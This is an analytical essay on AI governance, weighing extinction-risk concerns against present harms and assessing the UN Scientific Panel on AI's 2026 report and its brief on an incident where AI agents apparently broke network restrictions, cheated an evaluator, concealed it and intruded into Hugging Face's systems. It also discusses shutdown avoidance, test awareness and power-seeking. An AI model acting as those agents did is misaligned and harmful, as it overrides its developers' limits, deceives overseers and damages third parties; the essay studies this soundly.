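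California is a better test because the same politicians considered both subjects. A year after his veto, Newsom signed a law requiring frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Two weeks later he signed another requiring operators of companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and take extra care with children. The first law evidently didn't prevent the second, but one state's experience can't show what would happen in a parliament with less time or fewer staff.

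The European Union's AI Act began in 2021 as a proposal mainly about present harms, and negotiators later added rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Those rules started to apply in August 2025. Three months later, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 until as late as December 2027. The Commission said that technical standards were not ready and that companies needed simpler rules. Economic competition is a more likely cause of the proposed delay than fear of extinction, so the dates alone do not show that frontier models had taken priority over discrimination.

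### The agenda of the first AI summits

Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues (2024) reach a very different conclusion from Swoboda and colleagues. In *Mapping the Individual, Social, and Biospheric Impacts of Foundation Models*, they argue that prominent governance initiatives overemphasize technical safety and catastrophic or existential risks, and that this drew attention away from pressing social and ethical problems. Their main examples are the Bletchley summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023.

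To correct it, they reviewed research on the effects of foundation models, the large systems behind most current AI products. They sorted the harms into 14 categories and mapped their effects on individuals, society and the natural world. The harms include discriminatory output, violations of privacy and copyright, and the exploitation of workers and natural resources. Researchers had documented far more harms than the summits discussed.

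Domínguez Hernández and colleagues compare the summits' agendas with the research on AI's harms, not with an earlier period in which governments paid more attention to workers or the environment. Their comparison therefore doesn't show that the summits would have discussed those harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. Without that concern, the British government might have held no AI summit at all. The agreements also covered more than their reputation suggests. The Bletchley Declaration mentions bias, privacy and human rights, and in its code the G7 asks developers to deal with discrimination as well as with models that copy themselves.

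Swoboda and colleagues defend Bletchley's focus by comparing it with climate summits, which concentrate on global warming rather than habitat loss or air pollution. The comparison works only if other forums can take up the remaining subjects. Biodiversity has its own UN convention, with regular meetings. In 2023 governments had UNESCO's Recommendation on AI, but its meetings did not bring together the heads of the leading AI companies and several heads of government, as Bletchley did. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues have a good case that Bletchley gave the most prominent stage in AI governance to a narrow set of risks.

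Later AI summits shifted their emphasis from existential risk to opportunity, but people concerned about present harms gained little from the change. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the US standards agency, NIST, had told researchers working with its AI safety institute to drop references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". In this case, a government that wanted fewer restrictions on AI set back both sides of the dispute.

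### How the UN Panel has divided its attention

The UN Panel can choose which civilian risks to emphasise, so its work is a useful test of the fifth claim. Its preliminary report sets out eight main findings in 57 lettered points. The table classifies those points by subject.

| Subject | Points | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, mentioned by name | 3 | 5% |
| Control more broadly, including the three above, deception by AI and human oversight | 7 | 12% |
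| Concentration of AI, inequality and gaps in countries' capacity | 17 | 30% |
| Human rights, discrimination and children | 8 | 14% |

The other points mostly cover testing, practical uses of AI, cybersecurity and false information. Some classifications are debatable. For example, a point about the difficulty of testing AI agents counts towards control here but could belong under testing. Moving a few points would not put control ahead of inequality, which has more than twice as many points even on the broader definition.

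Word counts show a similar pattern. The main text of the report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses "loss of control" five times and "catastrophic" twice, but never "existential" or "extinction". It uses "child" or "children" more than 20 times. The report examines seven subject areas in more detail. One covers human rights, information and democracy, and another covers culture, personal autonomy and child safety. Loss of control is discussed in a third area, on security and the environment.

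The executive summary gives catastrophe more weight. The first of its three paragraphs on risks is mainly about present harms, such as sexual deepfakes and deaths linked to chatbots. The second is about catastrophic misuse and systems that people may not be able to control, and the third is about unequal exposure to risk and the concentration of power. A minister who read only these paragraphs would think that catastrophe took up about a third of the Panel's work on risk. Even so, present harms come first, and nothing in the report suggests that existential risk displaced them.

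#### The order of the briefs

The Panel's next publications fit the critics' account better. In its July report, the Panel promised shorter thematic briefs on "pressing issues as they arise". The first three examples were the environment, child safety, and how well governance instruments work. The Panel also mentioned possible briefs on subjects such as space, courts and financial markets, but it did not list loss of control as a topic.

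Yet the first brief, released on 21 September 2026, covered AI agents and the risk of losing human control. The second, released in November, covered countries' capacity to use and develop AI. Neither topic was among the Panel's first three examples.

An unexpected event explains much of the change. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between May and July, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), so the Panel could hardly have planned to study the incident in a report it published on 1 July. The promise to cover issues "as they arise" allowed for such a case. The list of subjects was also expressly incomplete and gave no dates, so the Panel did not miss a deadline for child safety or the environment.

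Timing also mattered. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains that the Panel issued the brief unedited while world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly's High-Level Week. The Panel's members evidently wanted leaders to have the findings that week. They could have released a brief on child safety in the same way.

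Urgency is therefore only a partial explanation. The July report described AI-generated child sexual abuse material as increasing exponentially. That is urgent by any ordinary standard, but the problem has built up over several years, so there is no single week in which it "arises". A body that responds to new incidents will tend to choose sudden dangers over chronic ones, even if none of its members thinks chronic harm matters less. Critics could reasonably call this a form of crowding out, but the cause would be a dramatic incident and the Panel's way of choosing subjects, not necessarily talk of extinction.

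The second brief makes it less likely that the Panel consistently favours catastrophic risks over present harms. It was about fairness between countries, even though the Panel published it the day before a special summit on AI safety, which the UN and the government of Barbados hosted in Bridgetown. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the brief's message was that countries can benefit by using existing systems, adapting open models or building smaller ones. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, adds that systems which work well in English may not work as well for speakers of other languages.

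Two briefs are too few to establish a pattern. But the Panel has limited time. It produced only those two in the nearly five months after its July report, and unless more people can work on briefs, each new one on one subject delays the others. A brief on child safety in early 2027 would suggest a short delay. If the Panel published several more on frontier AI before one on child safety, the critics' case would be much stronger.

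#### The rest of the UN's agenda

Other UN work on children has continued. Global Issues' *New coalition puts children’s rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026) reports that governments, companies, UN agencies and civil society groups launched a coalition on children's rights and AI at the Geneva Dialogue on 7 July. On 22 September, the day after the brief on loss of control, Volker Türk spoke at a high-level meeting in New York about protecting children from AI's dangers. In Global Issues' *‘Ask us first’* (2026), he describes children as "often the last to be asked for their views" on the technology.

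The meeting on children took place on the sidelines of the leaders' debate, and the heads of AI companies briefed the Security Council the next day. The Council's meeting had higher status, but holding it did not require anyone to cancel an event on children.

Governments had also set much of the Dialogue's agenda before the Hugging Face incident. A United Nations transcript lists capacity-building and open-source models among the subjects they had already chosen. The co-chairs then left extinction and loss of control out of their four areas of convergence. In the UN's negotiations, attention to present harms and development has limited discussion of existential risk more than the reverse.

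### Did fear of catastrophe help AI governance as a whole?

Some people who fear extinction claim that their warnings instead brought money and political attention to every kind of AI risk. Swoboda and colleagues think talk of existential risk can have this effect because it leads people to consider many ways AI could go wrong. They cite President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs a few months after AI scientists and company leaders warned of extinction.

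The timing fits, but the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is another possible explanation here too, because it made AI a political subject almost everywhere. If it explains why investment grew at the same time as fear of extinction, as Swoboda and colleagues say, it may also explain why governments became more interested in regulation. Some of the most important work on present harms, including UNESCO's Recommendation and the original proposal for the AI Act, came before both ChatGPT and the growth in fear of extinction.

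Individual institutions provide better evidence. Britain's institute was created largely because of concern about frontier AI, and it now has staff working on child abuse images. The network of safety institutes has compared how models behave in several languages, which helps people whose languages developers often neglect. In both cases, money raised for one purpose also served another. These examples are selective, however, since the British institute did not include bias in its work.

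Price thinks a shortage of time and money is itself a reason to study short-term and long-term risks together, because separate groups of specialists would work less efficiently. Sharing staff saves money only if the funder wants both kinds of result. A security agency that pays for tests of dangerous behaviour may have no interest in research on discrimination.

The UN Human Rights Office does more than any other part of the UN to defend people against present harms, but wider interest in AI has not protected it from cuts. Türk said in December 2025 that the office was about $90 million short of what it needed for the year and had lost around 300 jobs. The cause was a general shortage of money from governments, not spending on existential risk. But with so few staff to spare, any new task governments give the office, whether on frontier AI or on discrimination, is more likely to take people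 away from other work.

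## How strong is the evidence the UN panel has put forward?

The UN's evidence on loss of control comes mainly from the report the Panel released on 1 July 2026 and the brief it released on 21 September. In both, the Panel reviews existing research and reports no new experiments, so its findings are only as good as the studies and company disclosures behind them.

### How the Panel works

After an open call for nominations, Guterres recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. They come from 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany. They include computer scientists, economists, doctors, a philosopher and a journalist.

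The panel worked quickly, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings after it first met in March. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Maria Ressa said the panel wrote its July report in about a month and a half, using figures that ran only to May.

The General Assembly asked for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. At the launch, reporters asked several times what governments should do, and the co-chairs declined to recommend anything. Yoshua Bengio said that facts get distorted when people mix them with preferences, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. Nobody outside the Panel has to approve its findings, which protects it from political pressure but also makes the findings easier for a government to disown than the IPCC's.

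Each member of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promises not to take instructions from any government or other source. The Panel lists its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. Such ties would be a good reason to check the Panel's sources and its choice of subjects, but they would not show that a particular finding is wrong. The direction of any bias is also unclear, because an investor might want the Panel to play down the dangers or, if Timnit Gebru is right that warnings work as advertising, to play them up.

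#### What "broad consensus" means

The panel's members describe the July report as a "broad consensus" and say none of them has to endorse every point. They affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably they meant "unanimous"). They also say the report does not represent the views of the UN or any government.

Ressa said the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. That is reassuring about the report as a whole, but readers can't tell which findings she meant, because the report doesn't record who had reservations about what. A sentence on loss of control might have the support of all 40 members or far fewer.

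### What the July report says about catastrophe and control

According to the UN's page for the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the report's central warning is that current safeguards are failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities. The table lists the most relevant claims and the research the Panel cites for each.

| The Panel's claim | Research cited | What it supports |
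|---|---|---|
| The gap between AI's abilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | None in the executive summary, where the claim appears | Catastrophe is possible, with no probability given |
| "AI models are capable of active deception" | A 2024 survey of examples | Deception has happened, but the survey doesn't show how common it is |
| "AI models may understand when they are being tested" | A 2025 study of language models | A good test result is weaker evidence of safety |
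| The risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems gain more agency | None in that paragraph | A plausible trend of unknown size |
| Reliable ways of keeping control "remain underdeveloped" | A 2015 paper on designing AI that accepts correction | The problem was unsolved in 2015 |

The claims about control are the least well documented. The 2015 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is theoretical and predates today's language models, so it can't show that the problem remains unsolved. The Panel is probably right that it does. No developer has published a method that reliably controls highly autonomous systems, though the absence of a method is hard to support with a citation. A sceptical minister could still fairly ask for a recent review of the methods researchers have tried.

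The members write in their executive summary that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Researchers often design such experiments to provoke the behaviour, so the results show that a system can behave this way, but not how often it would do so when used in an office.

The members also write that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. That would be true whether an agent obeyed half the time or 99.9 per cent of the time. Even at 99.9 per cent, an agent given a million tasks a day would disobey about 1,000 times a day, and the danger would depend on what it did in those cases.

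Another weakness is that the Panel repeatedly cites the International AI Safety Report, a separate review that Bengio also chairs. That report is serious work by a large group of experts, but governments should not treat agreement between the two as independent confirmation.

#### What the Panel says science cannot yet establish

The Panel names seven areas where it cannot draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on economic growth and jobs, its environmental impact, how well governance instruments work, and AI's cumulative effects on people and societies. It finds that AI is lowering the expertise needed to attack with biological or chemical weapons, but says the extent of the danger, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, "remain poorly understood".

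The Panel's seven examples do not include loss of control, but they are only examples, and elsewhere the Panel calls the control of increasingly capable agents an unsolved problem. It handles uncertainty better on other subjects. On jobs, it shows that the evidence conflicts by citing both a study that found a relative fall of roughly 15 per cent in employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI and Danish data that show almost no effect. The July report has no similar comparison on loss of control, although experts disagree widely about how likely it is.

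In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the report's definition of AI, which describes machine systems that perceive, learn and act but leaves out the people who build and train them. Salvaggio fears that governments will copy this omission into their policies. The criticism of the definition is fair, but governments could learn whom to regulate from other passages in the report. The Panel writes that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm from AI-driven persuasion, and that private firms make many of the important choices about training, safeguards and release.

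### The evidence dilemma

The Panel's "evidence dilemma" is that proof may come too late to act on. The dilemma arises partly because research is slow and AI systems change while it is under way. Researchers have to notice a problem, collect data and publish a study before officials can start to draft a law. Bengio said that studies of AI's effect on employment take one or two years.

One study the Panel cites found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, if researchers spent a year and a half studying a system that can do an hour's work unaided, the newest systems would be able to do between six and 23 hours' work by the time they published. The Panel's figure soon looked dated, because in November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, put the doubling time on its largely software tasks at about 3.6 months.

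Some of the delay comes from developers' control over safety testing rather than from the pace of science. According to the Panel, government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share, and developers largely design the safety tests themselves. If the law required a developer to give independent testers access, officials could learn about a dangerous ability months earlier. The Panel, which calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", also suggests monitoring AI systems after release and keeping public records of incidents.

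The dilemma is a good reason not to demand proof of a catastrophe before acting, but it is not evidence that a catastrophe is likely. The same reasoning could support action against almost any feared technology. It also doesn't specify how cautious a government should be, unlike stronger versions of the precautionary principle. Ressa acknowledged that policy fails both if it waits for evidence and if it goes ahead without any.

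Bengio suggested choosing policies that would work in several possible futures. He said AI progress might stall next month, though he saw no evidence of a plateau, or it might speed up sharply as AI does more of the work of building its successors. Some people in AI companies thought this speedup could happen within 18 months to two years, but he was agnostic. A system for reporting incidents would be useful in either case and easy to abandon. A permanent ban on more capable models needs much better evidence, because it would give up large benefits if those models turned out to be safe.

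### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The September brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, is about a single case. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. According to the UN's summary of the brief, the agents acted without a human directing their individual steps. They got past network restrictions and communicated between test runs that were meant to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and they compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

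Hugging Face reported the intrusion in mid-July, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible. The known damage was small. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said it had found no changes to its public models, but the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. The only customer content involved was five datasets, apparently related to cybersecurity tests, according to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*.

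The Panel has much better evidence about what the agents did than about why OpenAI's precautions failed. It relied on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by METR and wider research. OpenAI had engaged METR and another group, Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* noted beforehand that METR's review would be brief and limited to specific questions, and that METR had said the review was not a full inquiry into the causes.

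#### The three conditions for loss of control

Bengio said researchers had long warned that three conditions could lead to loss of control, and that all of them came together in this incident. The Panel's reasons are roughly these:

1. **A misaligned goal.** The agents broke their restrictions and tried to conceal it. The Panel thinks training can produce such behaviour by rewarding a system for a high score, however it obtains the score.
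2. **The capability to pursue the goal.** The agents broke into the systems of two technology companies without step-by-step human direction.
3. **An environment that allows it.** The test network had weaknesses. In the press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that the immediate lesson is the neglect of basic cybersecurity practices.

The facts clearly support the claims about capability and environment. The claim about misalignment is more contested because it depends on how one interprets the agents' behaviour.

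Whether the incident was itself a loss of control depends on the definition. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for a time, which meets the Panel's definition. It does not meet the stricter definition in the International AI Safety Report, because the company had a clear way to regain control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents never copied their underlying models out of OpenAI's infrastructure. They were running on the company's computers, so the company could still turn them off.

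#### What the Panel declined to predict

The Panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. Its members write that some experts consider human extinction plausible while others think it highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. The brief is more open about disagreement among experts than the July report, though its subject is more alarming.

The Panel adds that uncertainty is not evidence that these systems will stay controllable, and that stopping these agents does not show that humans could stop more capable ones. Both statements are correct, but a government cannot use them to judge how worried to be.

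At one point the press release makes a bolder claim, that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The incident is limited evidence for such a general claim. If OpenAI neglected basic precautions, the agents mostly defeated weak safeguards, and it is unclear how they would have done against good ones.

### Misalignment or corporate negligence?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think the Panel misread the incident. Dignum was a member of the Advisory Body that proposed creating the Panel, so she is not hostile to UN work on AI. The article criticizes the Panel's choice of case, framing, remedy and openness.

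Tucker and colleagues ask why the Panel began with this incident and treated it as a problem of AI agents. They see a familiar failure of secure design, oversight and corporate conduct that happened to involve an agent. Much of this is right, but the agents' part was unusual. A badly secured test network normally causes no harm until a person finds the weakness, but in this case the software being tested found it.

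Critics of the brief's framing say it shifts blame from OpenAI to the model, which "did exactly what it was built to do". They argue that OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate options and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. But the agents also had explicit instructions not to go online, and they broke them. The critics' claim therefore holds only if "built to do" means what training rewarded, and the Panel calls that gap between reward and intention misalignment. A court could still hold OpenAI liable, whichever meaning is right.

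Tucker and colleagues are more persuasive about the brief's language. The Panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a human-like mind. But it then compares the agents' written reasoning to "motivated reasoning", a term from psychology, and describes agents as willingly risking their own reward for the benefit of the group. The critics reply that such messages show only what text is plausible given the training data and the context. The Panel gives a similar caution in its July report, where it says that researchers need to make sure a model's written reasoning is faithful to what the model is doing. The agents' actions are better evidence, because an agent's unauthorised connection to another company's network is a fact whether or not the agent had anything like a motive.

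#### Is liability enough?

The critics want governments to rely on liability for corporate misbehaviour. They think such misbehaviour is reason enough to act, without a disputed theory about catastrophe. Their case is strong for this incident, because Hugging Face knows who ran the agents and a court could estimate the cost of the break-in.

The Panel accepts that civil liability can place some of the costs of unsafe activity on those responsible, but it sees difficulties in proving causation, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and covering losses too large for one firm. The last problem matters most for catastrophic risk. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would help because an insurer could demand precautions in advance, but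 no insurer could cover human extinction.

The brief also reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, including incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but recommends none of them. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Panel, said assurance had to cover "both the AI itself and the system around it". Lu's remark partly answers the criticism that the Panel wants only technical fixes to models, since the system around a model includes the company's network, staff and procedures.

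Tucker and colleagues also criticise the Panel's "structural opacity". The Panel names its members, donors and support staff, but it does not publish its members' disagreements. It could address part of this criticism by publishing dissenting notes, as judges do.

#### Which facts would settle the dispute

Some people see evidence for both readings. Saxe, an expert interviewed by Scientific American, thought better planning could have limited the breach, but admitted not knowing the details of OpenAI's setup. Saxe also expected people to look back on the incident as a turning point, because models are now powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems. Recorded Future, which sells security services, calls the incident both a governance failure and the first known case of a model apparently carrying out a complete cyberattack by itself.

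Further tests and a full inquiry could show how much each cause contributed.

| Question | Answer that would point to misalignment | Answer that would point to negligence |
|---|---|---|
| What do the same agents do on a well-secured network? | They keep looking for ways round the rules | They rarely try |
| What if they have a permitted way to finish the task? | Many still break the rules | Nearly all stay within them |
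| Do they hide their actions when hiding earns no reward? | Often | Almost never |
| What did OpenAI's staff know beforehand? | They followed good practice, and it failed | They ignored known weaknesses |

Other AI companies have disclosed similar incidents. Bengio treats the recurrence of misaligned goals as a reason to question how companies train agents, while Tucker and colleagues see a pattern of careless testing across the industry. The leading companies use similar training methods and face similar pressure to hurry, so the incidents fit either explanation.

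Misalignment and weak security can both contribute to an escape, because an escape requires an agent that tries to get out and a barrier that fails. Suppose a company runs a million tests, an agent tries to break out in one of every 1,000, and the barrier fails in one of every 100 attempts. The company will have ten escapes. Halving either the number of attempts or the barrier's failure rate would prevent five of them. If more capable agents got past the barrier in one of every ten attempts, there would be 100 escapes, even if they tried no more often. This is a simple version of the Panel's worry about capability. The example also shows why good security is worth paying for even if misalignment is the deeper problem.

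### Will capable systems seek power?

The incident bears on an older argument that capable AI could be dangerous whatever its purpose. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power and less interference, and a system can't reach its goal if someone switches it off. A capable system might therefore seek power, meaning control over resources and its own future, even if nobody gave it that aim. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Bostrom's machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device is an extreme example.

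In 2021 the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for simplified decision problems. In a toy example, a system can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which keeps three others open. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it prefers, the system does better by staying on in three cases out of four.

Critics reply that developers don't choose an AI system's goals at random. A company can train a system to accept shutdown, and if the training works, it doesn't matter what share of imaginable systems would resist. A system could also resist shutdown without trying to take control. In 2024 the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that decision theory predicts some bias towards keeping options open, but he thought this gave at best weak support for the claim that superintelligent machines would probably cause an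 existential catastrophe.

Tucker and colleagues added a more practical objection in 2026. They attribute the agents' behaviour to the goal, the blocked alternatives and the weak rules that OpenAI gave them, without assuming any general tendency to seek power. But their explanation supports part of the argument they distrust. If an agent with a fixed goal will break into other systems when that is the easiest way to succeed, then unauthorised access is useful for reaching a goal that has nothing to do with power. The Institute for Security and Technology classifies the agents' behaviour as unauthorised resource acquisition for much the same reason.

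Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* gives the best answer to the critics. It argues that companies train agents to succeed at tasks, and that this training, rather than chance, could produce goals at several levels. A system might come to pursue success at its assigned task, the kinds of action that worked in the past, and greater capabilities that would make it more successful in general. The dispute is then about what training produces, which researchers can investigate.

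So far the evidence is better for some of these goals than for others. The agents used forbidden means to succeed at their tasks. But the access they gained was useful for a test, and there is no clear sign that they sought it for any other purpose. An agent that seeks power in general would keep collecting access after finishing the task.

Oversight also affects whether seeking power helps an agent achieve its goal. An agent whose training made it care only about finishing its task might have a 50 per cent chance of success within the rules, and an 80 per cent chance if it breaks them to get extra access and nobody catches and stops it. If the chance of being caught is *p*, breaking the rules succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − *p*), which is more than 50 per cent only when *p* is below 37.5 per cent. A company that catches half of all violations therefore removes the advantage of breaking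 the rules.

That works only if the agent can't avoid being caught. An agent that recognises when it is being tested could follow the rules during the test and break them later, when it is less likely to be caught. The July report's findings on deception and test awareness therefore matter more to this argument than its general statements about losing control.

### What a warning sign shows about extinction

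In the summer 2026 incident, agents used in ordinary development work at a leading company escaped their restrictions and broke into another company's systems. Until then, a sceptic could say that AI systems defied their instructions only in experiments designed to make them do so.

80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* draws a much larger conclusion. The organisation gives career advice and has ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. It writes that theoretical arguments are now "being borne out by reality", and thinks losing control of powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. The incident bears out the argument that agents can pursue a task in ways their developers forbade, but it doesn't test the claim that such behaviour will grow into a catastrophe.

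How much the incident should change someone's mind depends on how surprising it would otherwise have been. Suppose a minister thinks the pessimistic view, that control will get much harder as AI improves, is as likely as the view that ordinary security will be enough. The minister also thinks an incident like this had an 80 per cent chance of happening by now if the pessimistic view is right and a 40 per cent chance if it is wrong. After the incident, the minister should raise the probability of the pessimistic view from 50 to 67 per cent.

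An inquiry might find that the test network was so badly secured that an escape was likely in any case, with a 90 per cent chance on the pessimistic view and 80 per cent on the other. The same incident should then raise the minister's confidence in the pessimistic view only from 50 to 53 per cent. The more negligence explains the incident, the less the minister can learn from it about future systems, and the more about the company. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the argument between the Panel and its critics matters even to people who care only about extinction.

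Even the pessimistic view in this example is about control, not survival. For a loss of control to end in extinction, an AI system would have to keep pursuing a harmful goal for a long time, run on computers that humans could not shut down, and acquire some means of killing everyone or permanently disempowering them. People would also have to fail to stop it at every stage. The incident provides evidence about the beginning of that sequence but almost none about the rest.

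Aviation regulators learn a lot from near misses because they have records of many flights and crashes, from which they can estimate how often a given error leads to a crash. Nobody has such a record for AI and extinction, or could ever complete one. A year without another serious incident would not be very reassuring either, especially if AI agents are getting better at hiding what they do.

It would be a much stronger warning than this one if an agent copied itself to computers outside its developer's control, continued towards a goal after its task had ended, or defeated safeguards that independent experts had tested and considered sound. There would be good evidence of lower risk if capable agents repeatedly followed their instructions in well-designed tests that gave them the chance to do these things and no sign that they were being watched.

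## Can one set of rules serve safety, transparency and fairness?

The Panel does not estimate how likely human extinction is, so governments that want to regulate AI have to choose rules without an estimate. Several researchers think this is less of an obstacle than it seems, because they expect many rules to reduce both present harms and the risk of catastrophe. Their argument is easy to accept in general but harder to apply to particular rules, because some make AI safer by keeping it from people who need it.

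### Why some researchers treat the concerns together

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call the split between near-term and long-term concerns a mistake. They argue that people working on privacy or bias could use the forecasting and contingency planning that long-term researchers do, and that people worried about the distant future should care about today's policies and research, which could strongly affect what happens later. For example, a government that lets a regulator inspect hiring software gains staff and legal precedents that it could later use on frontier models. But an inspector who can check hiring software for bias may not know how to test whether an AI agent is hiding its abilities.

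Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose that the two camps agree on policies without agreeing on the reasons for them. Legal scholars call this an incompletely theorized agreement. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an example, since the governments that adopted it in 1948 had very different ideas about where rights come from. Stix and Maas suggest four subjects for such agreements: the publication of research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and protection from surveillance and manipulation. A human rights group might support a law limiting AI surveillance because the police are using it against protesters, while someone who fears existential risk might support the same law because a government could use the technology to stay in power forever.

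Stix and Maas also think experts have more influence when they are united. They contrast nanotechnology researchers, who quarrelled in public in 2003, with the scientists who agreed on policy goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. A few chosen cases can't prove the point, and the missile treaty also depended on both superpowers wanting it.

Stix and Maas admit that these agreements can break down when circumstances change, and can cut short a debate that might have produced a better policy. An agreement may also contain only vague principles, a problem UN texts already have. Nearly every government accepts "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but the phrase doesn't specify which tests a developer should run. Stix and Maas would prefer an agreement on something as specific as a certification scheme with named tests.

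Another argument for a single set of rules is that present harms could contribute to an existential catastrophe. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that existing AI could make such a catastrophe more likely or harder to handle, even if it could not cause one by itself. For example, social media algorithms that spread false claims about vaccines could make a deadly pandemic harder to stop. Competition over AI could raise tension between nuclear-armed states. AI surveillance could help a repressive government become permanent, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

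Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, suggests that AI's smaller harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. The paper contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one, in which many harms weaken society until a further shock destroys it. In its scenario, years of manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption have left people distrustful and markets fragile. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents, markets crash, riots spread, and governments that can no longer cooperate drift into war.

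Kasirzadeh argues that decisive catastrophes call for central control similar to nuclear non-proliferation. Accumulative ones call for a network of regulators that watch different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. One framework could include both approaches.

The scenario is possible, but societies have recovered from wars, blackouts and financial crashes. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is more interconnected than past civilisations, which explains why a collapse would spread but not why it would be permanent. Calling AI a risk factor also doesn't show how much of a limited budget it deserves, since war and poverty are risk factors too.

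Both arguments give people who fear extinction a reason to care about present harms, but only about those large enough to weaken society. A framework that treated present harms only as steps towards catastrophe could neglect someone arrested over a false facial recognition match, because that person's case barely affects the risk of extinction.

### What happens when money and time run short

The main objection to a joint framework is that the concerns compete for funding. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the divide between AI safety and AI ethics as a struggle over scarce resources such as attention and funding. Its analysis of 3,555 papers, initially classified by a language model, found that 95.4 per cent did not engage substantively with the other field. Only 59 papers brought the two together in depth, and 32 attacked the other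 field's approach. These figures suggest separation more than hostility, since a paper on a narrow technical problem often has no reason to discuss the other field.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found a similar separation in 6,442 conference papers. More than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. But 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had work that matched keywords from both fields, so the boundary is less strict in subject matter than in collaboration.

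Researchers' habits don't show whether governments have to choose between the concerns. Suppose the UN has $10 million a year for AI oversight. Separate incident-reporting systems for discrimination and loss of control would cost $3 million each, while a shared one would cost $4 million. Sharing would leave the UN $6 million instead of $4 million, which would ease the choice between testing frontier models and auditing welfare software but not remove it.

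Negotiating time is harder to share. If each of the 163 delegations at the Geneva Dialogue had spoken for five minutes, they would have needed more than 13 hours of a two-day meeting. A negotiation that covers every aspect of AI also lets a government delay one rule to win a concession on another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh set aside cases in which the two fields have incompatible aims, but diplomats would find those cases the hardest.

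The definition of AI safety can affect who gets funding before anyone debates the budget. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that if the term means only preventing catastrophes, work on present harms automatically gets lower priority and experts on those harms lose their say. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but rejects artificial general intelligence as the sole focus. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2024) published a harsher judgement that longtermists want the opposite of concrete rules such as the EU's AI Act. That judgement is hard to reconcile with the licences, inspections and liability that many people who fear extinction now demand.

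Immediate problems can also distract from distant ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite writers who warned that the COVID-19 pandemic was drawing attention away from climate change and nuclear proliferation.

### Seven instruments compared

The table sets out what seven kinds of rule could do for each aim, assuming that governments write them competently and enforce them.

| Instrument | Extinction risk | Transparency | Fairness between people | Fairness between countries |
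|---|---|---|---|---|
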